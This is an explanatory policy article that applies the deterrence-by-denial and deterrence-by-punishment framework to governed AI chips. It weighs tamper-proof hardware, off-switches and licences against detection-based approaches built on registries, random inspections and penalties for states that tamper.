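# Deterrence by Denial and Deterrence by Punishment in Hardware-Based AI Governance

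## Deterrence by denial, deterrence by punishment, and the governed AI chip

Deterrence means discouraging someone, in world politics usually a state, from taking an unwanted action by persuading them that they would lose more than they would gain. Hardware-based AI governance applies this idea to AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies and governments train and run large AI models. Manufacturers could build mechanisms into these chips that verify or restrict how their owners use them, and states could base an agreement about AI on those mechanisms. An owner that dislikes the restrictions may then try to break them. Deterrence by denial works when the owner holds back because it expects to fail or to spend too much, and deterrence by punishment works when it holds back because it expects to suffer afterwards, even if the attempt succeeds.

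### Denial, punishment and compellence

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder drew this distinction in a 1959 paper, *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*, and returned to it in his 1961 book *Deterrence and Defense*. Most people at the time associated deterrence with the threat of nuclear devastation. Freedman explains in *Introduction—The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* (2021) that the basic definition also allowed a quite different approach, in which the defender denies the enemy any gains.

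NATO's conventional forces in Europe became the usual example of denial. If tanks and infantry could stop a Warsaw Pact invasion, Moscow had nothing to gain by ordering one. The classic case of punishment is "assured destruction", the nuclear doctrine of Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense in the 1960s. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Tailoring Deterrence* (2025) defines it as the expectation that a threat to destroy an opponent's society could serve as the basic measure of an adequate deterrent. Such a threat could deter only through the retaliation that would follow an attack, since it would not have stopped any Soviet missiles.

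Most strategies mix denial and punishment, according to *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the evidence for the RAND Corporation. Snyder judged that US ground forces in Europe could not hold territory against a full Soviet attack, but he still thought them useful. The Soviet Union would need a larger force to overcome them, preparing that force would give warning, and a hard fight would make American retaliation more likely. Imperfect protections on a chip can work similarly. They may fail to stop a determined state but still push it into an effort large enough for others to notice.

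Thomas Schelling, an economist and one of the founders of deterrence theory, distinguished deterrence from what he called compellence. Deterrence keeps a state from doing something, while compellence forces it to do something, such as withdraw from territory it has occupied. Other states can try to deter a state from freeing chips from their restrictions, but once it has done so, they would have to compel it to shut the chips down or give them up. Freedman warns that at that point the violator may be the one deterring other states from disturbing the new status quo.

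### What makes a threat effective

Michael Mazarr, who led the RAND survey, condensed the research into three conditions for success in *Understanding Deterrence* (2018). The potential aggressor must not be too strongly motivated. The defender must make clear what it forbids and how it will respond. And the aggressor must believe that the defender has the capability and the will to carry out its threat.

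Mazarr and colleagues argue that unclear American signals before the invasions of South Korea and Kuwait let two highly motivated aggressors convince themselves that they could seize territory without a decisive American response. In 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American security perimeter in Asia that left out Korea. In 1990 the US ambassador in Baghdad indicated to Saddam Hussein that Washington had no official view on his territorial disputes with Kuwait.

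For a line on chips to be usable, outsiders must also be able to see when it is crossed. Breaching a chip's casing can leave a mark, but a laboratory's study of a few sample chips may leave no evidence. Small violations are also hard to deter. Deterrence theorists call it "salami slicing" when a state advances by steps too minor to justify a major response, and an owner could similarly free its chips from their controls a few at a time.

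A state's will to carry out a threat is harder to demonstrate than its capability. Schelling observed that there are threats a state would rather not fulfil, and a target that senses this reluctance may go ahead with the action the threat was meant to deter. For most of the Cold War, American policymakers assumed that standing firm in one crisis would make their threats more credible in the next, an idea Mazarr considers largely discredited. Leaders mostly judge whether an opponent would act in the case at hand, although recent dealings between the same two states can influence that judgment. A government therefore probably could not make its threats over chip tampering more credible by showing toughness on an unrelated issue.

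Even a credible threat fails if the target can live with the penalty. Mazarr and colleagues mention the criticism that Iran and Russia may fully believe American threats of further sanctions and not care. The penalty has to outweigh what the target hopes to gain, and for a desperate state, no penalty may be large enough. Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 because its leaders believed they faced national ruin otherwise.

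Deterrence by punishment also requires assurance, the promise not to punish a state that complies. Schelling wrote that the threatened pain has to appear contingent on the target's behaviour. A target that sees the threat as part of a general hostility has no reason to show restraint. The political scientist Paul Huth found some support for this in his 1988 study of crises in which one state tried to protect another. Reciprocal bargaining, firm but flexible, succeeded nearly 80 per cent of the time, while a defender's record of refusing to compromise cut the success rate by a third.

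### Why many theorists trust denial more

Mazarr reports that most classic studies regard denial as inherently more reliable than punishment. Rivals can see a defence and need not guess at anyone's intentions to find it credible. Snyder called defensive forces in or near a threatened area "the surest sign we can make to the enemy" that the defender values it. A threat to punish is harder to believe, because the target must be convinced that the defender will take new risks, including escalation, to carry it out. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), a study of denial strategies, adds that denial suffers less from the lack of transparency that hampers attribution (establishing which actor is responsible). A state can also demonstrate its defences in exercises, and it keeps more options if deterrence fails.

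The evidence for deterrence by denial is mixed. In the cases of failed deterrence that Huth examined, the defender's forces could not repulse the initial attack, or reinforcements could not decisively change the local balance, or both, which favours denial. But in an earlier review, Bruce Russett counted at least five cases in which the defender clearly could have won a major conflict, and concluded that even clear superiority does not guarantee deterrence. Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 without expecting success because it saw value in the attack itself. Signorino and Tarar (2006) confirmed that the balance of forces matters, but found that nuclear weapons, alliances, arms transfers and trade do too, and many of their findings contradict Huth's.

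*Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) describes a deeper problem with counting cases. States choose which threats to test, and a state that challenges a credible threat is likely to be unusually determined. When the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein dropped many of the less credible threats from a standard data set, deterrence failed more often in the remaining cases. A high failure rate among credible threats therefore does not prove that credibility is useless. The preference for denial rests more on reasoning about what rivals will believe than on measured success rates. The cases also concern armies and territory, so they apply to chips only by analogy.

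### How a governed chip works

A governed chip is an AI chip with built-in mechanisms that verify or restrict how its owner uses it. Governments find chips easier to control than algorithms or data. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that large training runs need physical facilities that use a lot of power, export controls can keep advanced chips from a buyer, and regulators can measure computation by counting operations. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments can require those companies to build in the mechanisms.

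One of the most comprehensive proposals is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. It joins the AI chip to an auxiliary guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world and has access to all data and instructions passing in and out. The guarantee processor can therefore track computation, encrypt results and sign statements about them. For example, it could certify that a company trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation without disclosing the exact amount. With different firmware, it could also block computations that break a rule. The chip's owner alone or a quorum of states might have the authority to change the rules.

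A secure enclosure surrounds the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. When its sensors detect an intrusion, the enclosure erases the secrets inside, including the private key the device uses to sign its statements. Without that key, the chip can no longer produce statements that other parties would trust. In a stricter configuration, the enclosure also blows microscopic fuses to permanently disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this response system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

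An operating licence is a signed authorisation with an expiry date. If the owner cannot renew it, the chip stops working or slows drastically. Ansari describes a RAND scheme under which a chip with a lapsed licence would drop to 1 per cent of its performance. Petrie and colleagues propose a similar rule for security updates, under which the guarantee processor would block the chip unless the owner installed new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months.

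Remote attestation lets a verifier check what firmware a chip is running without visiting it. The manufacturer fuses a secret key into the chip, the chip signs a report on its firmware with that key, and the verifier checks the signature. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has this function. But Nvidia designed the function for cloud services in which several customers share hardware, and it does not protect the chip's operation from physical attack. An attacker who extracted the key could sign false reports, so the value of attestation depends on how well the enclosure protects the key.

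Much of this hardware does not yet exist. In April 2026, Ansari judged FlexHEG verification, on-chip counting of operations and hardware off-switches to be technically plausible but found no working prototypes. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such chips, which would then take another four years to become widespread.

Tamper-resistant hardware is difficult to open or alter. Tamper-evident hardware keeps traces of an intrusion that an inspector can find later. Tamper-responsive hardware detects the intrusion and reacts, for instance by erasing its key. One enclosure can have all three properties. Resistance and response serve deterrence by denial because they deny the attacker a working chip. Tamper evidence serves deterrence by punishment. It doesn't stop the attack, and it matters only if someone looks for the traces and is prepared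 to act on them.

### The owner as attacker

A governed chip has to withstand attacks by its owner, whereas most computer security protects the owner from outsiders. The owner physically holds the chips, can work on them in private and can sacrifice some to learn how to unlock the rest. Because the owner may be a state, Petrie and colleagues call for an enclosure that could resist even highly motivated nation states, though they concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. Current confidential computing products, which shield data from the machine's operator, offer limited reassurance because their designers generally treat sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope.

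Ansari sorts attackers into three tiers:

- **Commercial actors** want to escape licensing costs or reporting duties. They mostly exploit weaknesses in firmware and licence checks, which manufacturers can in principle address with current techniques.
- **Well-resourced non-state actors** in permissive jurisdictions can add physical attacks with commercially available equipment, though only on selected chips.
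- **States** have specialised semiconductor laboratories and can reverse-engineer a chip or alter its circuits. Ansari considers it economically implausible for them to do this to thousands of chips one by one. He worries more about sabotage of the supply chain, where a single hidden flaw would spread through an entire production run.

Ansari considers protection against companies and non-state groups sufficient if circumvention costs more than compliance. Against states, he asks only that an attack leave evidence, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material. His point about scale holds for attacks that a laboratory must repeat on every chip. It is weaker for a class break, in which an attacker discovers one flaw that defeats every chip of the same design. The laboratory work then becomes a fixed cost,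 which a state with a large stock of chips can spread across all of them.

### A shorthand for the attacker's choice

*Deterrence theory*, a reference article, gives a common formula for deterrence. It holds when the cost of the threatened response, multiplied by the chance that the defender carries it out, exceeds the benefit of the action multiplied by its chance of success. The sections below use a shorthand of their own, which adds the expense of the attempt. Tampering pays if

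*pV* − *C* − *qS* > 0

The chance that the attacker obtains usable compute (computing power) is *p*, and the value of that compute to the attacker is *V*. The cost-to-break, *C*, is the money needed to free a given number of chips. The chance that others catch and punish the attacker is *q*, and the attacker's loss from the penalty is *S*. Denial lowers *p* and raises *C*, while punishment raises *q* and *S*.

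All five quantities are the attacker's own estimates, since a defence or a threat deters only if the attacker believes in it. *V* depends on the alternatives, so a state that thinks it will lose everything by complying will put it very high. *V* also depends on time. Compute that arrives years late may be worth little, so a long time-to-break helps the defender even when the attack eventually succeeds. *q* is the chance that someone detects the breach, attributes it correctly and then decides to act, so it is low if any of these steps is unlikely. Tamper-evident hardware raises *q* but does not change *p*. The penalty behind *S* could be a supply cutoff, sanctions or, under the proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) regime, sabotage of the violator's AI projects.

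The shorthand treats tampering as a calculation made at one moment. Mazarr and colleagues find that governments more often drift towards aggression over months or years, and a threat that would have worked early on may come too late.

It also assumes that a state that complies is never punished. If a compliant state instead expects punishment with probability *r*, tampering adds only (*q* − *r*)*S* to its expected losses. As *r* approaches *q*, that term falls to zero however severe the penalty is, and the choice depends only on *p*, *V* and *C*.

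## The case for denial: what hardened chips can prevent by themselves

If hardening worked well enough, states would not have to threaten anyone over AI chips. In the shorthand above, tampering is not worthwhile once the cost-to-break *C* exceeds *pV*, the value of the compute multiplied by the chance of obtaining it, even if *q*, the chance of punishment, is zero. Governments would not have to work out who tampered with a chip, find the will to retaliate or risk a wider conflict. Denial can also stop owners whom penalties would not deter. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that the actors most likely to use AI maliciously are the least likely to respond to international pressure and sanctions.

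An early version of the argument appears in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Legal systems usually penalise a violation after it has happened, which achieves little if the violation has already caused a catastrophe. Rules also fail if developers do not trust each other to keep them, because a developer that thinks a rival could ignore the rules will worry mainly about who releases more powerful systems first. The memo concludes that the hardware itself should make it technically impossible for any player to break an agreed rule alone.

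Its central requirement is that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check" on the chip, even through highly sophisticated physical tampering, without making the device permanently inoperable. This amounts to tamper-proofing, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines as putting tampering beyond the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets a lower standard than the memo and would accept a system in which circumvention costs more than it brings in for most actors in most circumstances.

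### How the designs would stop an owner

The secure enclosure must detect an intrusion and respond before the attacker can use its contents. One approach runs a fine electrical conductor through the enclosure wall and measures its resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone breaks the wall. Another fills the enclosure with radio waves and monitors how they reflect. The sensors need power even when the chip is in transit or unplugged, so the memo proposes batteries, powered shipping, or a circuit that destroys the chip when its power runs out.

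If an owner tampers with the chip, erasing its private key is enough to prevent false reports, but an owner who only wants computing power may not need the key. To stop that owner, Petrie and Aarne would have the enclosure permanently disable the chip, for example by applying a surge of voltage, altering one-time memory cells throughout the circuit, or burning the chip from the surface with a thin layer of material.

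Engineers developed many of these protections for bank hardware and smart cards, and AI chips are harder to protect. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to pass through the same barrier that keeps intruders out. An enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to build, but an attacker who defeated it would gain access to many chips at once, and nobody could open it for repairs without weakening its security. O'Gara and colleagues also warn about false alarms. If each chip had one false alarm every ten years on average, a fleet of 100,000 would have about 27 a day, and each could destroy an expensive processor. Designers may therefore have to make the sensors less sensitive than would be best for security.

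Operating licences can stop chips that a regulator has lost track of. The regulator cannot reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection, but the chip will still stop when its licence lapses. The weakness is the part that checks the licence, since an attacker who disables it can run the chip without a licence.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of independent security blocks in each chip to remove this single point of failure. Each block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, and the block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and switching the chip on resets it to zero. When the allowance runs out, the block halts a small but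 essential piece of the chip's logic, such as a switch that routes data.

Petrie estimates that one block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. An attacker usually needs only one weak point, but to use this chip without permission, they would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. If each attempt had a 99.9 per cent chance of disabling a block without causing damage, the chance of disabling 5,000 blocks without an error would be 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7 per cent.

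Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough. In smart cards, protection against leaked signals and induced faults takes space, power and design effort, and he thinks the published figure leaves little room for it. His objection probably applies more to design effort than to area. Even if every block were three times as large, 10,000 of them would occupy about 1.5 per cent of the chip.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently. If all 10,000 blocks have the same design, they share any logical flaw in it. Petrie suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none. The licensing authority's signing keys are another shared weakness, because a thief could use them to issue unlimited valid licences without touching the chips. Petrie would split control of the keys among several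 parties and use different keys for different batches of chips.

### How much security existing hardware offers

The closest existing products are hardware security modules, tamper-responsive devices that protect cryptographic keys for banks and governments. The US standard FIPS 140 rates them on four levels. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the highest rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these devices, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. A hardware security expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) was much less confident, saying that the security community had broken the guarantees of every such module it had obtained.

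Neither observation is much evidence of what states can do, since they would not announce their successes. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that the current standard, FIPS 140-3, was not explicitly designed with nation-state attackers in mind, and lists specifications for resisting such attackers among the work still to do. Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but say it is hard to estimate what each additional device would cost them.

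Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what it would cost to break a hardened AI accelerator. The nearest figure comes from *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), which proposes a chip that runs a finished AI model and estimates that extracting the model by physical reverse engineering would cost $50,000 or more. The equipment would cost $500,000 to $2 million to buy, or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to rent. The estimate draws on attacks against cryptographic chips, and the paper concedes that a sophisticated attacker might do it for less. It also concerns copying information out of a chip. Removing the controls from a chip that must still work afterwards could cost much more or much less.

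Any such figure would also go out of date. O'Gara and colleagues report that the microscopes and ion-beam tools used to inspect and alter chips are becoming cheaper. Newer chips have smaller features, which make it harder to find and change a particular circuit. But a chip's features are fixed when it is made, while the tools continue to improve, so its cost-to-break will tend to fall over its working life.

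### Freeing a fleet one chip at a time

An invented example helps to test Ansari's claim that physical attacks do not scale. Suppose a state owns 100,000 governed chips, that it costs $10,000 to free one of them, and that its workshops can process 500 a day. The total cost and time are then:

- 100,000 chips × $10,000 = $1 billion
- 100,000 chips ÷ 500 a day = 200 days

A company trying to avoid reporting rules would almost certainly give up at that price, but a great power might not. Petrie assumes that a clandestine non-state project against his off-switches could have $1 billion to spend, and O'Gara and colleagues note that the largest data centres under construction will cost billions of dollars. Ansari is right that attacking more chips does not lower the price per chip, but this alone does not make the attack unaffordable. At $10,000 each, 5,000 chips would cost $50 million. Cost alone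 would deter a rich state only if the price per chip were far higher. At $100,000 each, a fleet of 100,000 chips would cost $10 billion.

The delay may be a greater obstacle than the cost. The state would first need time to develop the method and train its staff. It would then have half its fleet after 100 days and all of it after 200. In a close race between AI developers, this delay could make the compute much less valuable. The state could shorten the wait by opening more workshops, and at 2,000 chips a day the work would take 50 days. The limit would then be the supply of specialists and equipment, which would take time to expand even with more money.

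Self-destruction raises the cost further. If the enclosure destroyed half the chips during the attempt, the state would get 50,000 working chips for its $1 billion, or $20,000 each, and would lose what it had paid for the other 50,000. The tamper response therefore lowers *p* and raises the cost of each success, and its effect is largest when the attacker cannot buy replacements.

The number of chips the attacker needs matters too. Petrie's off-switches are meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. In the example, 10,000 chips would cost $100 million and take 20 days. Hardening that protects against training a very large model may do little to prevent smaller projects.

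### Class breaks

The fleet calculation collapses if the attacker discovers a class break. The cost of freeing *n* chips can be written as

*C* = *F* + *cn*

where *F* is the one-time cost of developing the attack and *c* is the cost of applying it to each chip. Hardening against physical attacks keeps *c* high. A flaw in the firmware or in the logic of the licence check could bring *c* close to zero, leaving only *F*.

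The table compares the $10,000 physical attack with a hypothetical class break that costs $200 million to develop and $50 per chip to apply. For simplicity, it ignores the physical attack's development cost.

| Chips freed | Separate work on every chip | Class break |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 million | about $200 million |
| 100,000 | $1 billion | $205 million |
| 1,000,000 | $10 billion | $250 million |

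With these numbers, the class break becomes cheaper at about 20,000 chips. It would also be much faster to apply, perhaps as fast as the owner could install new software. States with large fleets therefore have the most reason to search for such flaws and the most money to do it. Petrie and Aarne imagine a state assigning thousands of technical experts to the search after openly breaking an agreement.

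Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but not flaws in the silicon. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers this problem especially severe when the same chip both runs and checks AI workloads. Tighter security could then mean delaying or replacing the whole chip, against the manufacturer's commercial interests. The paper expects that without a major effort, possibly including the replacement of millions of insecure chips, these on-chip mechanisms will probably have irreparable design flaws that let owners circumvent them. It adds that the effort may be feasible over a longer period, and that existing mechanisms may turn out to be secure enough. It suggests separate verification hardware as an alternative, which engineers could design for security alone.

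Even a repairable flaw can be dangerous under a ruleset-based agreement, in which the chips themselves block prohibited computations. Aarne and Petrie propose that each chip accept an update only if all or most participating states have signed it, so that no state could rewrite the rules alone. But a state that secretly discovered a flaw might refuse to sign the repair and use the flaw to escape rules that still bound everyone else. Aarne and Petrie think fear of this could make ruleset-based agreements unacceptable to many important states.

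### Compromise during production

An attacker can also weaken the chips before anyone relies on them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of security requirements for AI facilities, warns that someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses all its other protections. States that help design the chips could also introduce subtle weaknesses, which Petrie and Aarne say may be very hard to rule out. The 2024 memo's proposal did not cover the security of the assembly chain.

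Aarne and Petrie are more hopeful about this threat than Ansari. They would have several countries oversee the factories, assign chips to customers at random, and examine a random sample of the finished devices in detail. If examiners sample one device in 1,000, and 1,000 devices contain a backdoor, the chance that at least one of them enters the sample is

1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 63 per cent

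The chance that sampling catches at least one compromised device is above 99.9 per cent if 10,000 are compromised, but only about 1 per cent if ten are. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting tampering with a large fleet than with a handful of chips. It also works only if the examiners recognise the backdoor, and O'Gara and colleagues note that hidden changes become harder to find as chips grow more complex.

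### Theft of a model

An attacker who wants a trained model may need to break only a handful of chips. Governed chips could keep a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, encrypted so that the model runs only on governed chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that breaking one device may be enough to take a powerful model out of this system.

This reverses the odds that favour the defender of a large fleet. If an attack on a chip holding the model has a 5 per cent chance of success, and the enclosure destroys the chip whenever the attack fails, an attacker with 50 such chips would still have a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Most of the chips would be lost, but the attacker could copy the stolen model as often as it liked, and no later improvement to the hardware would undo the theft.

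Hardening can thus be much more useful for one rule than for another enforced by the same chip. A cap on the size of training runs may still work after the loss of a few hundred chips, but the loss of a single chip may defeat a rule that keeps a dangerous model inside governed hardware. The second rule therefore needs a much lower *p* for each attempt.

### Ways around governed chips

An owner that can find chips without controls does not have to break a governed one. Manufacturers have already sold large numbers of uncontrolled chips, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock grows as long as governed designs are delayed. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the new hardware to all leading designs. The older generation would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful at the frontier of AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9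 years from when manufacturers begin work.

Retrofitting existing chips could shorten the wait, though an attacker may find an added component easier than a built-in one to separate from the chip it controls. Aarne and Petrie also propose a census of existing chips, based on manufacturers' records. They expect the census to find most chips, because a few companies hold the majority in large data centres, but they do not think it could prove that no government has a secret data centre.

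They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, which are hard to assemble into very large clusters unnoticed. Such cards can still run or adapt an existing model, but Aarne and Petrie expect that malicious users would be unlikely to obtain a powerful model if governed chips protected its weights. The exemption's safety therefore depends partly on preventing model theft, where hardening has the least room for error.

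A state could also make new chips without the controls. In 2025 no state had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, according to Aarne and Petrie, which makes secret production difficult. This obstacle may not last. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in key areas such as advanced lithography (the process that prints circuits onto silicon) and another that Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. He concludes that governments can require governed hardware only while the industry remains concentrated, and that this period is limited.

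Hardening also cannot prevent a state from openly leaving an agreement. In a verification-based agreement, chips only report on their use, so the state can stop providing reports and keep running them. A ruleset-based agreement offers more protection, because the chips keep enforcing the rules after the state leaves. The state would have to break the protections on its chips or gradually replace them with chips of its own. Aarne and Petrie see the resulting delay as a major advantage, because it gives other countries a chance to react and makes a sudden race less likely. But a state that has left openly no longer needs to hide its workshops and can devote far more people to them.

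### When chips could be left unsupervised

The 2024 memo suggested that governed chips could remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections. Aarne and Petrie examined the same possibility the following year and concluded that a system could work without a registry only under three conditions:

1. Everyone can trust all the devices to be perfectly tamper-proof, which includes disabling themselves beyond repair when they detect tampering.
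2. Everyone can trust the mechanism always to block violations, so that there is no need for deterrence by punishment.
3. Nobody is concerned that chips without the mechanism could be used to break the rules.

They consider it "very unlikely" that these conditions will hold when states first rely seriously on the technology. Early enclosures will probably not stop every attack by owners with unrestricted access, and large stocks of ungoverned chips will still exist.

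The condition that chips always block violations also fails, for a reason that better enclosures would not fix. To enforce a rule fully automatically, a program must be able to tell from technical information alone whether a computation is dangerous, but the danger often depends on what people do with the result. Someone who uses a model to find weaknesses in a computer system may want to repair them or exploit them, and the computation looks the same in both cases. Chips can more easily enforce simple limits, such as a maximum amount of computation for a training run. For other powerful models, Aarne and Petrie would combine such limits with an expectation that developers share verifiable results of safety tests. Other states would again have to decide what to do if a developer refused.

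They still think a mature ruleset-based agreement might eventually let most AI compute go untracked. Until then, they would register governed chips and their owners so that inspectors could check a random sample for signs of tampering.

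## The case for detection followed by punishment

States could start relying on governed chips before anyone can make them tamper-proof, provided that tampering leaves traces and the state responsible is punished. The hardware then has to preserve evidence of an attack, which is easier than defeating one. This approach tolerates a fairly high *p*, the chance that an attacker obtains usable compute, and relies on *qS*, the chance of punishment multiplied by the loss it would cause, for deterrence.

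*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is an early statement of this view. It calls tamper-evident chips a "promising and relatively feasible next step" and considers them secure enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. Later generations would move towards full tamper-proofing, reducing the need for inspections. Ansari sets the same standard for attacks by states, and adds that the evidence could come from cutting a chip open or from inconsistencies in ownership records. Aarne and Petrie assume that states could use some form of retaliation to deter any attack they can detect.

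Traces of tampering on a chip matter to an owner that wants to keep the tampering secret, but only the expected response can deter a state that is ready to leave an agreement openly.

### Whether tampering would show

An owner with unlimited physical access can probably defeat a chip's remote attestation. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, argues that a later inspection may still expose the attack, because most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are almost impossible to hide. Tamper-evident packaging would make the damage even harder to hide.

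*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice, and calls for more research before anyone relies on it for AI chips.

The argument also covers only physical attacks. A class break that the owner can install as software may leave the casing untouched. Inspectors would then depend on the chip's own logs, which the same flaw might let the owner falsify. A backdoor built in at the factory also leaves no later damage for inspectors to find. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the available ways to check chip production and concluded that no single technique gives sufficient protection.

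### Registries

Inspectors cannot draw a fair sample of chips without knowing which chips exist and who has them. The registry Aarne and Petrie propose would list governed chips, powerful ungoverned chips, data centres, chip factories and chipmaking machines. Inspectors would visit a random selection of each to check that registered owners still have their chips, that data centres contain no undeclared clusters, and that factories are not making unregistered processors.

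The registry also helps with attribution. If it lists a damaged chip's owner and country, other states have an obvious suspect. Without that record, they might find a chip with its controls removed and not know whom to punish.

Ansari expects chip registries to be feasible in the near term, since fewer than two dozen factories made chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023. Software could also check roughly where a chip is. A server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

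A covert chip supply chain would make the registry incomplete, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that one would be very difficult to build. The paper estimates that inspections of chip factories, including audits of their inventories, could be ready in less than a year.

### The arithmetic of random inspection

Suppose inspectors draw *n* chips at random from a large fleet. The chance that they find at least one case of tampering is

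1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Here *p* is the chance that a single draw exposes tampering, which is a different quantity from the *p* in the shorthand. If the owner has tampered with 1 per cent of its chips and inspectors always recognise the signs, *p* is 0.01. A sample of 300 then gives

1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95 per cent

If inspectors recognise only half the cases, *p* falls to 0.005 and the chance of detection to 78 per cent. The table shows how quickly that chance drops when the owner tampers with fewer chips.

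| Share of chips tampered with | 300 inspected, every case recognised | 300 inspected, half of cases recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 95 per cent | 78 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 26 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 3 per cent | 1.5 per cent |

The size of the fleet hardly affects these figures, so 300 inspections work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000. In a fleet of 100,000, the rows correspond to 1,000, 100 and 10 chips. Random inspection, like sampling at the factory, is therefore much better at detecting a large cluster than a model theft.

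The value of further inspection depends on why inspectors miss half the cases. If they overlook individual chips at random, inspecting a second round of 300 raises the total chance of detection from 78 to 95 per cent. But they may recognise the marks of one tampering method and not those of another. If there is an even chance that the owner has a method that leaves no visible marks, detection cannot rise above 50 per cent, however many chips the inspectors examine. Research on what tampering looks like would then be worth more than extra inspectors.

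Slow attacks are easier to catch. The state in the earlier example freed 500 chips a day from a fleet of 100,000. After 30 days it would have altered 15,000, and a random sample of 300 chips from the fleet would contain about 45 of them. Even inspectors who missed half of those at random would almost certainly find some. Hardening that only slows an attacker can therefore raise *q* by giving inspectors more time.

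False findings could be a problem too. If one untouched chip in 1,000 had marks that looked like tampering, perhaps from a clumsy repair, an honest owner would face a 26 per cent chance of at least one false finding in a sample of 300. Punishing a state over a single suspicious chip would raise *r*, the chance that a compliant state suffers anyway, and weaken the incentive to comply. Inspectors could reduce this risk by examining suspicious chips more closely and drawing a second sample before they accuse anyone.

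### How many inspectors a large agreement would need

Shavit designed a system to detect prohibited training runs. Each chip's firmware would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, and the owner would have to match every fingerprint to a record of a permitted training run. For each sampled chip, an inspector would check the serial number, read the saved fingerprints and look for physical tampering with the logging system. Inspections could happen at the data centre or, if the owner did not want inspectors there, at a neutral site.

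One incriminating chip is enough to expose a whole run, so larger runs can be caught with fewer inspections. Shavit calculates that, for an owner with 100,000 chips, inspectors would need roughly 3,000 samples a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations within 30 days of its end. For a run about 50 times larger, 60 samples a year would be enough.

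He also estimates how many inspectors it would take to catch a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations anywhere in the world, assuming a global stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. They would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employed in 2021. The number of chips to examine grows in proportion to the global stock, so with 100 million chips, catching a run of the same size would require about 2,320 inspectors.

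The calculation applies only to chips that owners submit to monitoring. Shavit could not find a simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and would exempt some chips from logging until someone finds one. The calculation also assumes 1,000 chips per inspector, but careful physical examination could take much longer.

Ansari considers physical inspection deployable today, but says it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous coverage. Aarne and Petrie propose tamper-resistant cameras to cover the time between inspections. Chips could also record when they lose power, and owners would have to explain any interruption long enough for tampering.

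### Intelligence and informants

Inspectors cannot sample chips in undeclared buildings. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes unilateral verification, such as satellite imagery and spying, from cooperative verification, in which a state helps to demonstrate its own compliance. Unilateral methods can reveal the broad outline of another state's activities, including its investment in computing and power, but not reliably which computations it runs. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify compliance with rules on data centre computations today but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

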